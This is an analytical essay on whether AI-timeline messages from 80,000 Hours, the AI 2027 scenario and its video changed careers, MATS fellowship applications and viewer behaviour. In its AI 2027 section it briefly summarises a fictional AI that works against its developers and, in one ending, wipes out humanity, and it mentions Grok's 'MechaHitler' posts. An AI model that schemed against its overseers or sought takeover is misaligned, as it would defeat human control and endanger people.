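Applications and clicks are only steps towards a career change. 80,000 Hours has tried to count career changes directly since its early years. For *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), it asked people whether engaging with it had caused them to significantly change their career plans. Of 218 respondents, 85 said yes. Staff then removed 13 they had counted the year before and checked the rest against their criteria.

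80,000 Hours has changed how it counts career changes several times. By 2018, it was awarding points to each plan change and had adjusted the weightings. In 2019 it introduced the "criteria-based plan change", which requires that a person took a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without the charity. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the charity had increased their impact, and 266 of them met this standard. If the chance was exactly 30% for each of the 266, the charity would have caused about 80 of the changes.

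The charity also interviews the people whose careers it thinks it has improved most. In the forum discussion of the 2021–22 review, its former head of impact evaluation wrote that these interviews take hundreds of hours and yield results years late. The former head added that the ratings depend on judgement calls that even the same assessor makes differently at different times, and that interviewees may tell staff what they think staff want to hear.

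All of these methods are attempts to estimate what someone would have done without 80,000 Hours. Measuring the effect of the message about short timelines would require estimating what they would have done without that message. A nurse who moves into AI policy because an adviser introduced her to an employer would count as one plan change, and so would a programmer who does so because an article persuaded him that AGI was five years away, so the total doesn't separate changes caused by the message from other changes.

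The published summary of the 80,000 Hours user survey contains no question or answer about AI timelines. It covers which organisations, people and books had influenced respondents' careers, how they had heard of the charity and effective altruism, and which problems they considered most pressing. The questionnaire may have covered more, because the charity prepared the summary for the Centre for Effective Altruism and included only results relevant to that organisation.

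The respondents were also far from a random sample. The charity recruited them through its newsletter, podcast and adverts, and wrote personally to people it believed it had helped. This is a sensible way to find success stories, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate how common they are.

In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 59% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours as important for getting them involved in the movement, more than chose anything else. It was also second only to personal connections as an influence on respondents' ability to have a positive impact, with 34% choosing it as one of the largest. That figure was 31% in 2022, but respondents could then choose at most three influences and in 2024 as many as they liked, so the difference probably means very little. The charity clearly matters to people in effective altruism, but these results don't show whether its forecasts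 matter to them, and it had a large following before it made any announcement about 2030.

According to the marketing team, people take about two years on average to change career after first hearing of the charity. The large intake of 2022 should therefore have led to a wave of career changes around 2024 and 2025, just as short-timeline messages were becoming more prominent. Anyone who saw career changes rise in 2025 could easily attribute them to the AGI announcement, even if the people involved had first heard of the charity through a free book in 2022.

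A small 2017 trial of social media adverts by 80,000 Hours suggests that the apparent effect on careers depends heavily on the measure used. Eighteen months after the adverts ran, 70 people who had discovered the charity through them said it had changed their career plans in some way. The marketing team reported that "at least one" had switched to a career the team was especially excited about.

### When the recruiter believes the forecast

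Timeline forecasts can also affect people's careers indirectly, by changing which services 80,000 Hours offers. From 2018 to January 2021, it ran a headhunting service that gave employers lists of promising candidates. It paused the service because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and because it thought it was running too many programmes for its size. It says it restarted the service in 2023 because it knew more potential candidates, there were more suitable jobs, particularly in AI safety and policy, and its staff had come to think that transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon. If time is short, filling current vacancies becomes more attractive than inspiring students who are years away from starting work.

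A civil servant could get an email from a hiring manager because her name was on one of these lists, and take the job, without being told that AGI may arrive by 2030. Someone else's belief that it might would still be part of the reason she got the email.

The numbers of searches and placements are small but growing. By mid-2025 the charity had run 491 searches since the restart and had learned of 24 placements in which a search made some difference. In August 2026, De Santis reported more than 40 placements since 2025, and 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter, compared with 129 searches in all of 2024. Much of this growth is probably due to automation, since language models have cut the human work in a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. AI progress therefore helped to fill AI safety jobs by making searches faster, separately from any effect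 on people's views.

It is hard to say how much timelines influenced the decision to restart. The growth in suitable jobs might have been reason enough. 80,000 Hours (2023) had already listed a relaunch among its possible projects for that year, and the published summary doesn't mention timelines.

In the announcement, the staff based their forecasts on the resources going into AI development and the speed of recent progress, which is largely news about AI capabilities. But other people's forecasts influence them too. Benjamin Todd, the charity's co-founder, told Qureshi in May 2026 that he had been "pretty shocked" on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that February. Several of the forecasters he considered most reliable had put a 10% chance on AI automating AI research that year. He then promoted a book of career advice that covers three timelines, the shortest with AGI by 2029. A message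 that changes the mind of one person in his position could affect thousands of people's careers, even if none of them trace their decisions back to it.

Advisers' beliefs also affect whom they choose to help. The charity's advisers now approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. On its 2026 advising page, the charity describes the service as most helpful for people who are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress soon. If a later study finds that people who received advice had shorter timelines than others, the difference may simply reflect whom the charity looked for.

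### People's own accounts

Unlike the totals, individual accounts can describe what people saw and why they changed careers. Joshua Clymer, the Columbia student on a gap year at the Center for AI Safety, gave Marketplace a forecast as well as his remarks about GPT-4. He thought there was a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to work in AI safety while the job still existed. His reasoning therefore includes a timeline, but it is longer than the ten-year limit of a short timeline. He also doesn't mention anyone who convinced him of it.

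A colleague in the same office had left a computer science degree at Stanford. The reporter says only that he left because AI was developing so rapidly. He may have been referring to improvements he had seen in the models, forecasts he had read about their future, or both.

AI capability is much more prominent in a more recent case. Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, interviewed Clara Shih, who left Meta because she expected AI to displace entry-level and junior jobs soon and wanted to do something about it. The headline attributes her decision to her experience of AI agents, not to a forecast with a specific date. Her new work also concerns jobs, so it wouldn't count as a move into AI safety, even though AI caused the career change.

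Accounts like these are useful for ruling out causes that came too late, as Clymer's rules out GPT-4 as a reason for his decision to leave Columbia. They can also show that a message reached someone, which none of the charity's totals can. If a few hundred people who had recently changed career described their reasons freely, and hardly any mentioned a predicted date for advanced AI, that would be decent evidence against the idea that such dates influence career choices.

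They are much worse at showing that a message was necessary. A woman who says that an article about AGI by 2030 made her quit her job can accurately report what she read and how it felt. But she can't observe what she would have done without the article, and she might have quit two months later after trying a new AI model. She also may not be able to tell whether the date, the danger or the invitation to speak to an adviser persuaded her. By the time anyone interviews her, she probably works among people who talk about timelines every day, so a date may come to mind more readily than it did when she decided to quit.

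Selection is at least as big a problem. A reporter who visits an AI safety office meets only people who went to work there. Marketplace also spoke to someone who hasn't gone into AI safety, Sharon Korinek, who used to do work like that of a chief financial officer. She and her husband expect AI to become smarter than most humans. She no longer sees the point of returning to an office job, isn't saving for her children to go to college, and has decided to take an extra, very expensive vacation.

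## Applications to MATS and other AI safety fellowships

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced researchers for about three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows work full time on a research project and receive funding, housing and an office. According to *Applying to MATS* (2026), about three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security.

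MATS's application figures cover only people seeking to work on AI safety, unlike those from 80,000 Hours, which combine all causes. Applications grew from under 500 per cohort in 2023 to about 2,200 for Summer 2026, but MATS also changed its application process, advertising and size over that period.

### Applicants by cohort

The pilot programme in winter 2021–22 took a handful of people nominated from an introductory AI safety course. Open applications began with the Summer 2022 cohort.

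| Cohort | Application dates | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | About 95 | 31 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | – | 461 | 60 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Opened by 21 October 2023 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | Closed 7 April 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | Opened by 21 September 2024 | 878 | About 80 | About 9% |
| Summer 2025 | Closed 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | About 100 | 4.3% or about 7% |
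| Winter 2026 | – | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 5.7% |

The counts from Summer 2024 onwards come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and cover only completed applications. The Summer 2022 count of about 95 is an estimate based on that cohort's 31 fellows and 33% acceptance rate. In Summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 people for an initial training phase, and 60 continued to the research phase. The Winter 2024–25 rate assumes that MATS filled all 80 places it expected to have, a figure taken from *MATS mentor selection*.

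### The jump before April 2024

Summer cohorts attract more applicants than winter ones, probably because students are free, so summers are best compared with other summers. Applications rose by 157% from Summer 2023 to Summer 2024, by 23% the next year and by 52% the year after that. Growth averaged about 69% a year over the three years, but it was much faster in the first year than in the other two.

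In that jump, applications nearly tripled in about half a year. The round that opened in October 2023 drew 429 applicants. The next one closed on 7 April 2024, after a two-week extension that MATS noted in its *Program Overview*, and drew 1,184. None of the best-known messages or model releases came out during that half-year. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement had all appeared by the end of May 2023, and *Situational Awareness* didn't appear until June 2024.

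The events of late 2022 and early 2023 could still have caused the jump after a delay. 80,000 Hours' users take about two years on average to change career, so a year's delay before applying to a fellowship is plausible. But the effect would have had to be almost absent in October 2023 and very large by April 2024.

Part of the jump is the usual difference between winter and summer. The two later winter cohorts were each followed by a summer cohort about 70% larger, and a 70% increase on 429 would be about 730. That leaves some 450 applicants to explain. People who would otherwise have waited may have applied early, because the Summer 2024 form also took applications for the following winter. Adding each year's two cohorts together avoids this problem, and the total still rose from 890 for the two rounds of 2023 to 2,062 for the next two, and then to 2,750.

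Applications grew almost fivefold between Summer 2022 and Summer 2023, an even larger proportional increase. ChatGPT came out between those two cohorts, so this increase best fits an effect of capability news. But growth like this could be expected for a new programme anyway, since hardly anyone can have heard of MATS in early 2022. MATS also advertised more widely for Summer 2023, with a Twitter post and mentions on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Before applications closed, MATS said it had not yet seen a massive influx from these sources.

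### After the announcements of spring 2025

The 80,000 Hours announcement came out about four weeks before the Summer 2025 deadline, and *AI 2027* came out about two weeks before it. That cohort had the slowest summer-on-summer growth in the table, at 23%. This is weak evidence against an effect, because people had only a few weeks to read a scenario, rethink their careers and complete an application with several stages.

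The next round is more informative because people had months to respond. Winter 2026 had 48% more applicants than Winter 2024–25, so growth seems to have sped up after the spring of 2025, consistent with a delayed effect of the messages. However, the Winter 2024–25 count may have been unusually low because people could already apply for that cohort through the Summer 2024 form. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 may also explain some of the growth.

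The Summer 2026 round ran while two *AI 2027* authors were reporting longer timelines. If applicants had been responding to each change in those forecasts, MATS would have received few applications. It seems more likely that most applicants either didn't notice the change or didn't think a few extra years made much difference.

### Whether growth slowed in 2026

The 52% increase between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 may be an illusion, because MATS appears to have counted applicants at different stages.

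Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said that MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who applied at the first stage for Summer 2025 and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The cohort had about 100 places, and 7% of 1,454 is 102, so the 1,454 applicants in the table must be those who completed every stage. If those 102 places represent 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 2,370 people must have applied at that stage.

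For Summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review, in which everyone filled in a general form and MATS then decided who could apply to particular mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. Of these, 1,991 passed the first screening, 804 reached the stage of applying to mentors, and 126 received offers. The 2,210 in the table are therefore people who completed the general form, most of whom never got the chance to complete every stage.

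Applications in 2026 were about 7% below the number of people who applied at the first stage in 2025, but 52% above the number who completed every stage. The true change in interest could be anywhere between these figures, because the 2026 form may have replaced some of the later stages. Depending on which 2025 count is used, the acceptance rate either rose from 4.3% to 5.7% or fell from about 7% to 5.7%.

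So growth may have slowed sharply in 2026, or even stopped. The Autumn 2026 cohort will give a cleaner comparison if MATS keeps the central review. MATS took applications for that cohort from 12 May to 7 June and had expected at least as many as for the summer.

### The small fall in late 2023

Applications fell by 7% between the two 2023 cohorts, from 461 to 429. MATS had just cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which may explain the drop.

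The season better explains the 7% fall, which is small compared with the falls of 26% from Summer 2024 to the following winter and 11% from Summer 2025 to the winter after that. MATS also had more competition in the winter of the 7% fall. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two programmes of its own, including the Astra Fellowship, and set the same stipend as MATS.

MATS surveyed alumni about pay before making the cut. The average respondent would have taken part for $2,160 a month, less than half the new $4,800 stipend, and 35% would have done it for free. MATS knew of one person who hadn't applied because of the lower rate. As MATS acknowledged, the survey left out anyone who hadn't taken part because the stipend was too low. Still, the answers suggest that many of the people who get in care much more about the work than about the stipend.

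### One jump and several growth rates

Kidd wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (September 2025) that applications to MATS had been growing by 70% a year, and wondered whether AI safety as a whole was growing at the same rate. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives a slightly higher figure of 80% a year.

Both rates are about right if counting starts in 2023. Applications grew by a factor of 1.78 a year between Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, and by 1.74 a year between the winter cohorts of 2023–24 and 2026. But between Summer 2024 and Summer 2026 they grew by a factor of only 1.37 a year, even using the higher count for the final cohort. The high rates come largely from a jump before April 2024, so quoting them as annual rates makes one big increase look like steady exponential growth.

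BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, has reported much faster growth. Kidd passed on a figure from BlueDot's Josh Landes, who said that its application rate was increasing 4.7 times a year. The figure came without a starting number or a period, and one good advertising campaign can multiply a small programme's applications several times. If the figure is even roughly right, though, interest has grown fastest in introductory courses, which require much less commitment than three months of full-time research.

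Jobs have grown much more slowly. *AI safety undervalues founders* estimates that the number of researchers in the field grows by 25% a year. A rough headcount of technical AI safety organisations shows similar growth of 26% a year, from about 300 full-time staff in 2022 to 600 in 2025. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Kidd supplied some of the data for the headcount. The headcount also leaves out many academics who work on safety outside these organisations.

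Some teams are growing much faster than the field. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode from around the start of 2026, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit, was doubling. He also said that hiring managers have money and vacancies but find few candidates who are good enough. If so, a message about short timelines would add researchers mainly by reaching people already close to the hiring standard.

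Pivotal, another AI safety research fellowship, expanded from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, its staff estimate that they accept about 3.5% of applicants. They also guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed much the same for two years, because places have increased along with interest. If Pivotal's own rate stayed the same, its applications rose in 2025 to about two and a half times their 2024 level, a much faster increase than at MATS.

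But large increases also occur in programmes unrelated to AI safety. *UTRIP 2025 Participants* (2025) shows that applications to a University of Tokyo science internship from its eight main countries nearly doubled in the same year.

### Other reasons to apply

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, MATS doubled its places from 60 to 120 and increased its mentors from 15 to 100 between Summer 2023 and Summer 2026. The extra places can't explain most of the increase in applications, which grew more than twice as fast as places. The extra mentors might explain most of it, since the number of applicants per mentor fell from 31 to 22 over the same period. Each mentor offers a research topic, and some already have a following. In 2023, MATS was mainly a programme for technical alignment research, and by 2026 it also had tracks in policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure. The new subjects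 probably account for only a modest part of the increase, since 76% of Summer 2026 applicants selected the empirical research track.

The recruiters' own timelines may have contributed to this expansion, as with the headhunting service at 80,000 Hours. MATS said in 2023 that shorter timelines made its goals more important, though its managers hadn't changed their own forecasts much because these were already fairly short.

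Ha (2025), a member of MATS's operations staff, advertised the programme on an academic mathematics mailing list three days before the Summer 2025 deadline. For Summer 2026, MATS sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who build and follow AI. MATS also deliberately recruited more people at the first stage than mentors could review, planning to reduce the number afterwards.

The interview with Kidd shows how hard it is to separate advertising from messages about timelines, because it contained both. The interview wasn't part of the sponsorship, but the host urged listeners who were excited about AI safety research to apply to the programme by 18 January. Kidd then spent the first few minutes on timelines, treating 2033 as a reasonable median for AGI and mentioning a 20% chance of it by 2028.

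*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes reducing risks from unaligned AI as one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problems" and asks people to apply, but its opening pitch gives no AI timeline. The longer *Applying to MATS* uses the same wording. People who responded to these posts may well have had a timeline in mind, but they would have got it elsewhere.

MATS's growing reputation could increase applications for years, even if the news had no effect. By early 2026, MATS had supported more than 500 researchers, who had written over 160 papers and founded organisations such as Apollo Research. Someone choosing a fellowship in 2022 had almost none of this record to go on. Each cohort also adds alumni who can recommend the programme to friends and colleagues.

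Jobs in AI safety can pay well. Kidd collected the salaries that AI safety and effective altruism non-profits reported on US tax forms, and the most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000. The forms mostly cover senior or highly paid staff, so typical pay was probably lower. AI companies often pay more, and some applicants may see MATS mainly as a way into machine learning research.

A critic who hires for another AI safety organisation said that by the end of the programme, half the participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was wrong, but agreed that many mentors now care more about research skill than about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He added that fellows probably spend much more time on experiments, and less on strategy documents, than they did three years earlier. If the critic is even partly right, many fellows must have applied for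 reasons other than an argument about when AI might become dangerous.

Few early MATS alumni seem to have gone on to make AI more powerful. In a 2024 survey of alumni from the first four programmes, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research, either at an organisation or independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Fewer than half of the alumni responded, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to respond.

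MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of Summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. Without them, there would have been about 1,630 applicants. Recent events can't have created the repeat applicants' interest in AI safety, although they may have sustained it. Repeat applications also make growth continue after its original cause has gone, because when many people apply, many are rejected, and some of them apply again the following year.

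The same person can also apply to several programmes. Kidd encourages this, because experience at another fellowship strengthens an application to MATS. One commenter on Pivotal's post was making as many applications as they had energy for. If applying to several programmes is becoming more common, every fellowship could report more applications even if no more people want to join the field.

MATS shortened its application form for Summer 2026, and most people could finish it in one to two hours. In earlier years, mentors often set long questions and tasks, so an application in 2026 shows less commitment than one in 2023, at least until the later stages. One mentor, Neel Nanda, asks applicants to do ten hours of research.

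Language models make applying even easier. MATS forbids applicants to use them unless a particular form or test allows it, but many seem to have done so. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports on 2,104 Summer 2026 applicants whose writing MATS ran through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram scored at least one answer from 772 of them (37%) at 0.9 or higher out of 1 for AI-written text.

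The detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in English as a second language and use AI to edit their work. The 37% includes anyone with even one flagged answer, so people who wrote more answers had more chances to be flagged. On the question that the most applicants answered, 22% were flagged.

In the extreme case where none of the 772 would have applied without AI help, 1,431 applicants would remain, slightly fewer than the 1,454 who completed every stage in Summer 2025. This almost certainly overstates the effect, since most people who use AI to polish an application could presumably have written one themselves. Some of the 2025 applicants must have used AI too. Still, AI progress may have raised applications by doing some of the writing, without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous.

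A boom in university AI safety groups looks like a weaker explanation for the rise in applications than the others. It should have increased the share of applicants who were students, but MATS found that this share stayed within a fairly narrow band. Whatever raised applications seems to have affected people who had left university about as much as students.

### What MATS asked its applicants and fellows

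The obvious way to find out whether timelines influenced applicants is to ask them when they expect AGI. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether three answers on the Summer 2026 form predicted which applicants mentors would choose. Those answers covered how applicants ranked different ways of making AI safe, what they had already done in AI safety, and how long they had been involved, but not when they expected AGI.

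The last answer could still be useful. Someone who said in January 2026 that they had been involved for two years would have started in early 2024. If MATS published these answers by month, they would show whether unusually many people entered the field after ChatGPT, the pause letter or *AI 2027*. People round their answers, so a peak at exactly one or two years wouldn't mean much.

MATS has also asked fellows what they would have done without the programme. In Winter 2023–24, over a third said they would most likely have done alignment research anyway, 24% on their own and 13% with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. One fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship or, failing that, continued PhD research. In Summer 2023, the most common alternatives were also a job at a technology company,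 independent study and independent research.

Like 80,000 Hours' counts of plan changes, these answers don't show what people would have done without the message. The fellow who would have done alignment research alone might have first taken up the subject because of an alarming forecast. The answers do suggest that many fellows had decided on AI safety before they applied, so a message published shortly before a deadline would have changed little for them. The answers also come only from the 15% of applicants who were accepted. The other 85% may have been less committed, and they make up most of the fast-growing applicant numbers.

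## The AI 2027 scenario and its video

*AI 2027* is easier to study than most short-timeline messages because it has a year in its title and both its versions have known release dates. The written scenario came out on 3 April 2025, and 80,000 Hours released a video version on 9 July. Millions of people watched the video, so if messages about a near date bring in many applicants or donors, this one should have done so.

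### Other AI news in the same weeks

The scenario and its video both came out amid a lot of other AI news. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro nine days before the scenario, the same day OpenAI added a hugely popular image generator to ChatGPT. Meta released Llama 4 two days after the scenario. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April.

July was also crowded with other AI news. On 8 July, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The video and a new model, Grok 4, both came out on 9 July. Over the following two weeks, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI released an agent that could carry out tasks on a computer, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

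A student who signed up for an AI safety course in late April 2025 may have read the AI 2027 scenario, tried o3, or done both. Moving either release by a few weeks would hardly have helped separate the scenario's effect from that of new models, because AI companies were releasing notable models nearly every month.

### The story and its authors' forecasts

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are unreliable assistants. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by the end of that year AI has thrown the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. China steals one of the models, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later one is working against them.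 In the "race" ending the company keeps going, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending the company regains control of its systems, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a response, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which called the race ending the only realistic one and described the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

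The scenario's date came mainly from one author, Kokotajlo. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median was eleven years later. The AI Futures Project's record of their forecasts shows that their medians were much closer by the time they published.

| Date | Event | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
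|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Team starts the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | Scenario published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Video released | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Authors add a note about the date | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Authors correct press reports | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | First quarterly update | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |
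| November 2026 | Response to METR's estimate | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across authors) |

Readers who took 2027 for the authors' median had some reason to do so. The scenario describes AI's progress over that year as "roughly our median guess", though this may refer to the speed of progress rather than the date. The note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year came more than seven months after publication.

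Lifland's record also provides decent evidence that other people's beliefs can shorten a person's own timeline. He moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines, but he also says he has forgotten why he made the change. For an earlier move, from 2050 to 2038, he suggests faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revised forecast. Lifland keeps records of his forecasts and still can't tell how much of that twelve-year shift came from a new model and how much from a colleague, so someone who changed career two years ago will probably also struggle to identify what influenced them.

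The revisions after publication mostly followed new evidence about AI. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project cited faster growth in the length of coding tasks that models could complete, and Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues named METR's estimate as the biggest reason for moving to 2027 in November.

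The video stayed the same throughout. 80,000 Hours announced in March 2026 that the video had passed 10 million views, so roughly a million or more people watched it that winter, when its central date was earlier than either man's median.

### What the video cost and how many people saw it

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to its authors. 80,000 Hours had expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and around 197,000 people had subscribed to the new channel, AI in Context. The video cost about $160,000, made up of roughly $50,000 in direct costs and about 450 hours of staff time.

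The charity's website, podcast, books and earlier videos together received about 579,000 hours of attention in 2024. The AI 2027 video received more than twice that in under six months, at a cost of about 11 cents per hour of attention.

The average viewing lasted about ten of the video's 34 minutes, so many viewers must have left long before the two endings and the pointers to career advice that follow.

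The video's views were also spread out. 80,000 Hours reported nearly two million views in the first week and over three million in the first month, so almost two-thirds of the December total came after that month. Comparing applications from the two weeks before and after 9 July would therefore miss most of the audience.

Nobody knows how much an hour of watching video is worth, but 80,000 Hours thinks a reasonable estimate is between a 300th and a third of the value of an hour spent reading its website. People read the site for about 157,000 hours in 2024. The video was worth about eleven days of that reading at the low end of the range and three years at the high end. The charity considers even the low figure acceptable for the money, but the two figures imply very different effects on people's careers.

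The video's makers say they "don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the head of the programme said the team hadn't yet settled on a final measure and so didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch compared AI safety YouTubers by multiplying viewing time by ratings of the audience's quality, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits the goals of AI safety. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* approves of the three ratings but argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. That seems right, because a person who watches for five minutes and then applies for a fellowship matters more for this purpose than a hundred people who watch to the end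 and do nothing, even though the hundred add more viewing time.

### The video about Grok

On 2 October 2025 the same team released its second long video, about Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* presents it as a postmortem, whereas the blurb for the AI 2027 video says that superhuman AI "in the next few years is frighteningly plausible". The Grok video therefore gives a rough idea of how a video by the same presenter and production team performs when it isn't centred on a forecast date.

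| Measure, late December 2025 | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes as a share of views | About 4% | About 5.7% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

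The AI 2027 video had more than three times as many views. It had been out almost three months longer, but that probably explains little of the gap, since viewing of both had slowed. By March 2026 it had over 10 million views and the other had over 3 million, so the ratio had barely changed.

On average, viewers watched a larger share of the Grok video than of the AI 2027 video and were more likely to click "like" on it. People who saw the Grok video listed were also more likely to start watching. The AI 2027 video gained slightly more subscriptions per view. Its extra attention came from reaching more people, and none of these figures suggest that a near date had a stronger effect on each viewer.

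The date is only one of many possible reasons for that wider reach. The AI 2027 video was the channel's first, and the charity announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people. Its story builds to an emotional climax, while the makers felt that the second half of the Grok video trailed off. People also shared the AI 2027 video more in group chats and on social media. Some viewers found the Grok video too hard on Musk, and others found it too soft.

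A new channel or a skilled team is less convincing as a full explanation for the video's success because other channels also did well with the topic. 80,000 Hours notes that a BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was an outlier success for the BBC, and that the YouTuber Mithuna got 8.1 times her average with a video on the same subject. 80,000 Hours may well have remembered the successes and not the flops, but the topic itself seems to attract viewers.

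Even so, besides a date, the topic includes human extinction, a race with China and a former OpenAI employee's warning about his old industry. The title under which the video passed 10 million views, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, doesn't contain a year. The team tested different titles and thumbnails on viewers and considered this testing crucial to the video's success. If one of those tests compared the same title with and without "2027", its results would be better evidence of how much the date attracts viewers than the comparison with the Grok video is.

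People who watch the video also do not necessarily apply for AI safety jobs or donate. They may watch a story about the end of the world just because it is a good story.

### Signs that viewers acted

The video programme's stated aims include causing career changes, raising the status of relevant ideas and motivating people to act. The makers' retrospective gives no figures for course sign-ups, advice requests, fellowship applications or donations that came from the video. The makers wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but weren't sure what to ask them to do. Without a clear request, a message can change many people's beliefs but leave hardly any trace in records of what they did.

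The retrospective reports that two people in an online workspace for the AI safety community said the AI 2027 video was the one thing they would recommend to a friend who wanted to understand AI risk. It also reports that someone interviewing important people said *AI 2027* was the one thing that had "cut through". These anecdotes suggest that the story reached people and that they found it persuasive, but neither involves a donation or a job change.

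An effect on applications would show up in annual figures only if it were large. If one in every thousand views by December had led to a request for advice from 80,000 Hours, the charity would have received about 8,900 extra applications, nearly as many as in all of 2024, and the increase would be hard to miss. If one in every hundred thousand views had done so, there would have been 89 extra applications, less than 1% of the 2024 total and too few to detect in annual figures. Those 89 applications could still be a good return on $160,000 if a few of the applicants became researchers.

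80,000 Hours' other figures for late 2025 show little sign of a very large effect. Website visits fell after the charity cut its advertising, and its job board missed its target for clicks in the last quarter, which the charity attributed to staff prioritising a new personalised portal for users. A very large number of viewers looking for AI safety jobs might have made up for both changes, but a modest number could easily have gone unnoticed.

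Fellowship applications are somewhat more consistent with an effect, since growth in MATS applications seems to have sped up in the first full round after the scenario and the video. But other events could also explain this, and the published totals don't show how many applicants had seen either version of *AI 2027*.

Likes and new subscriptions are the largest measured responses, and each takes a single click. Almost 200,000 people subscribed to see more videos like this one, which is useful to the channel because it will make further requests of them. Some may act later, since 80,000 Hours' users take about two years on average to change career. At that average pace, someone who discovered the charity through the video in July 2025 would change career around mid-2027.

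### Complaints about alarmism and missing arguments

Viewers' ratings of the video were 97.3% positive. But 80,000 Hours found recurring complaints in the comments that the video was alarmist and too speculative, framed AI as a contest between the US and China, and showed too much faith in what language models could become. The retrospective lists these complaints without answering them.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus doubted that AI agents could go from stumbling to great in about six months. He also accused its writers of ignoring the field's long history of broken promises, such as driverless cars by 2017. The scenario has held up better than that history would suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 was slower than they had predicted, but that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

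Matt Reardon, another critic, objected mainly that the video doesn't make an argument, and thought the Grok video did better. The makers chose to tell a story because they thought a new channel should open with something compelling, and that a video explaining why AI might threaten human existence would depend more on viewers already trusting them. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions demands more trust than an argument whose assumptions people can inspect. The reader has a point about persuasion, but the view count suggests the makers were right that a story would get people to watch.

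The team later moved towards Reardon's position, though not necessarily because of him. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours introduced its third video, which covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It said it had felt that the first two videos were "circling around the central message", and that it wanted to go through the whole argument at least once.

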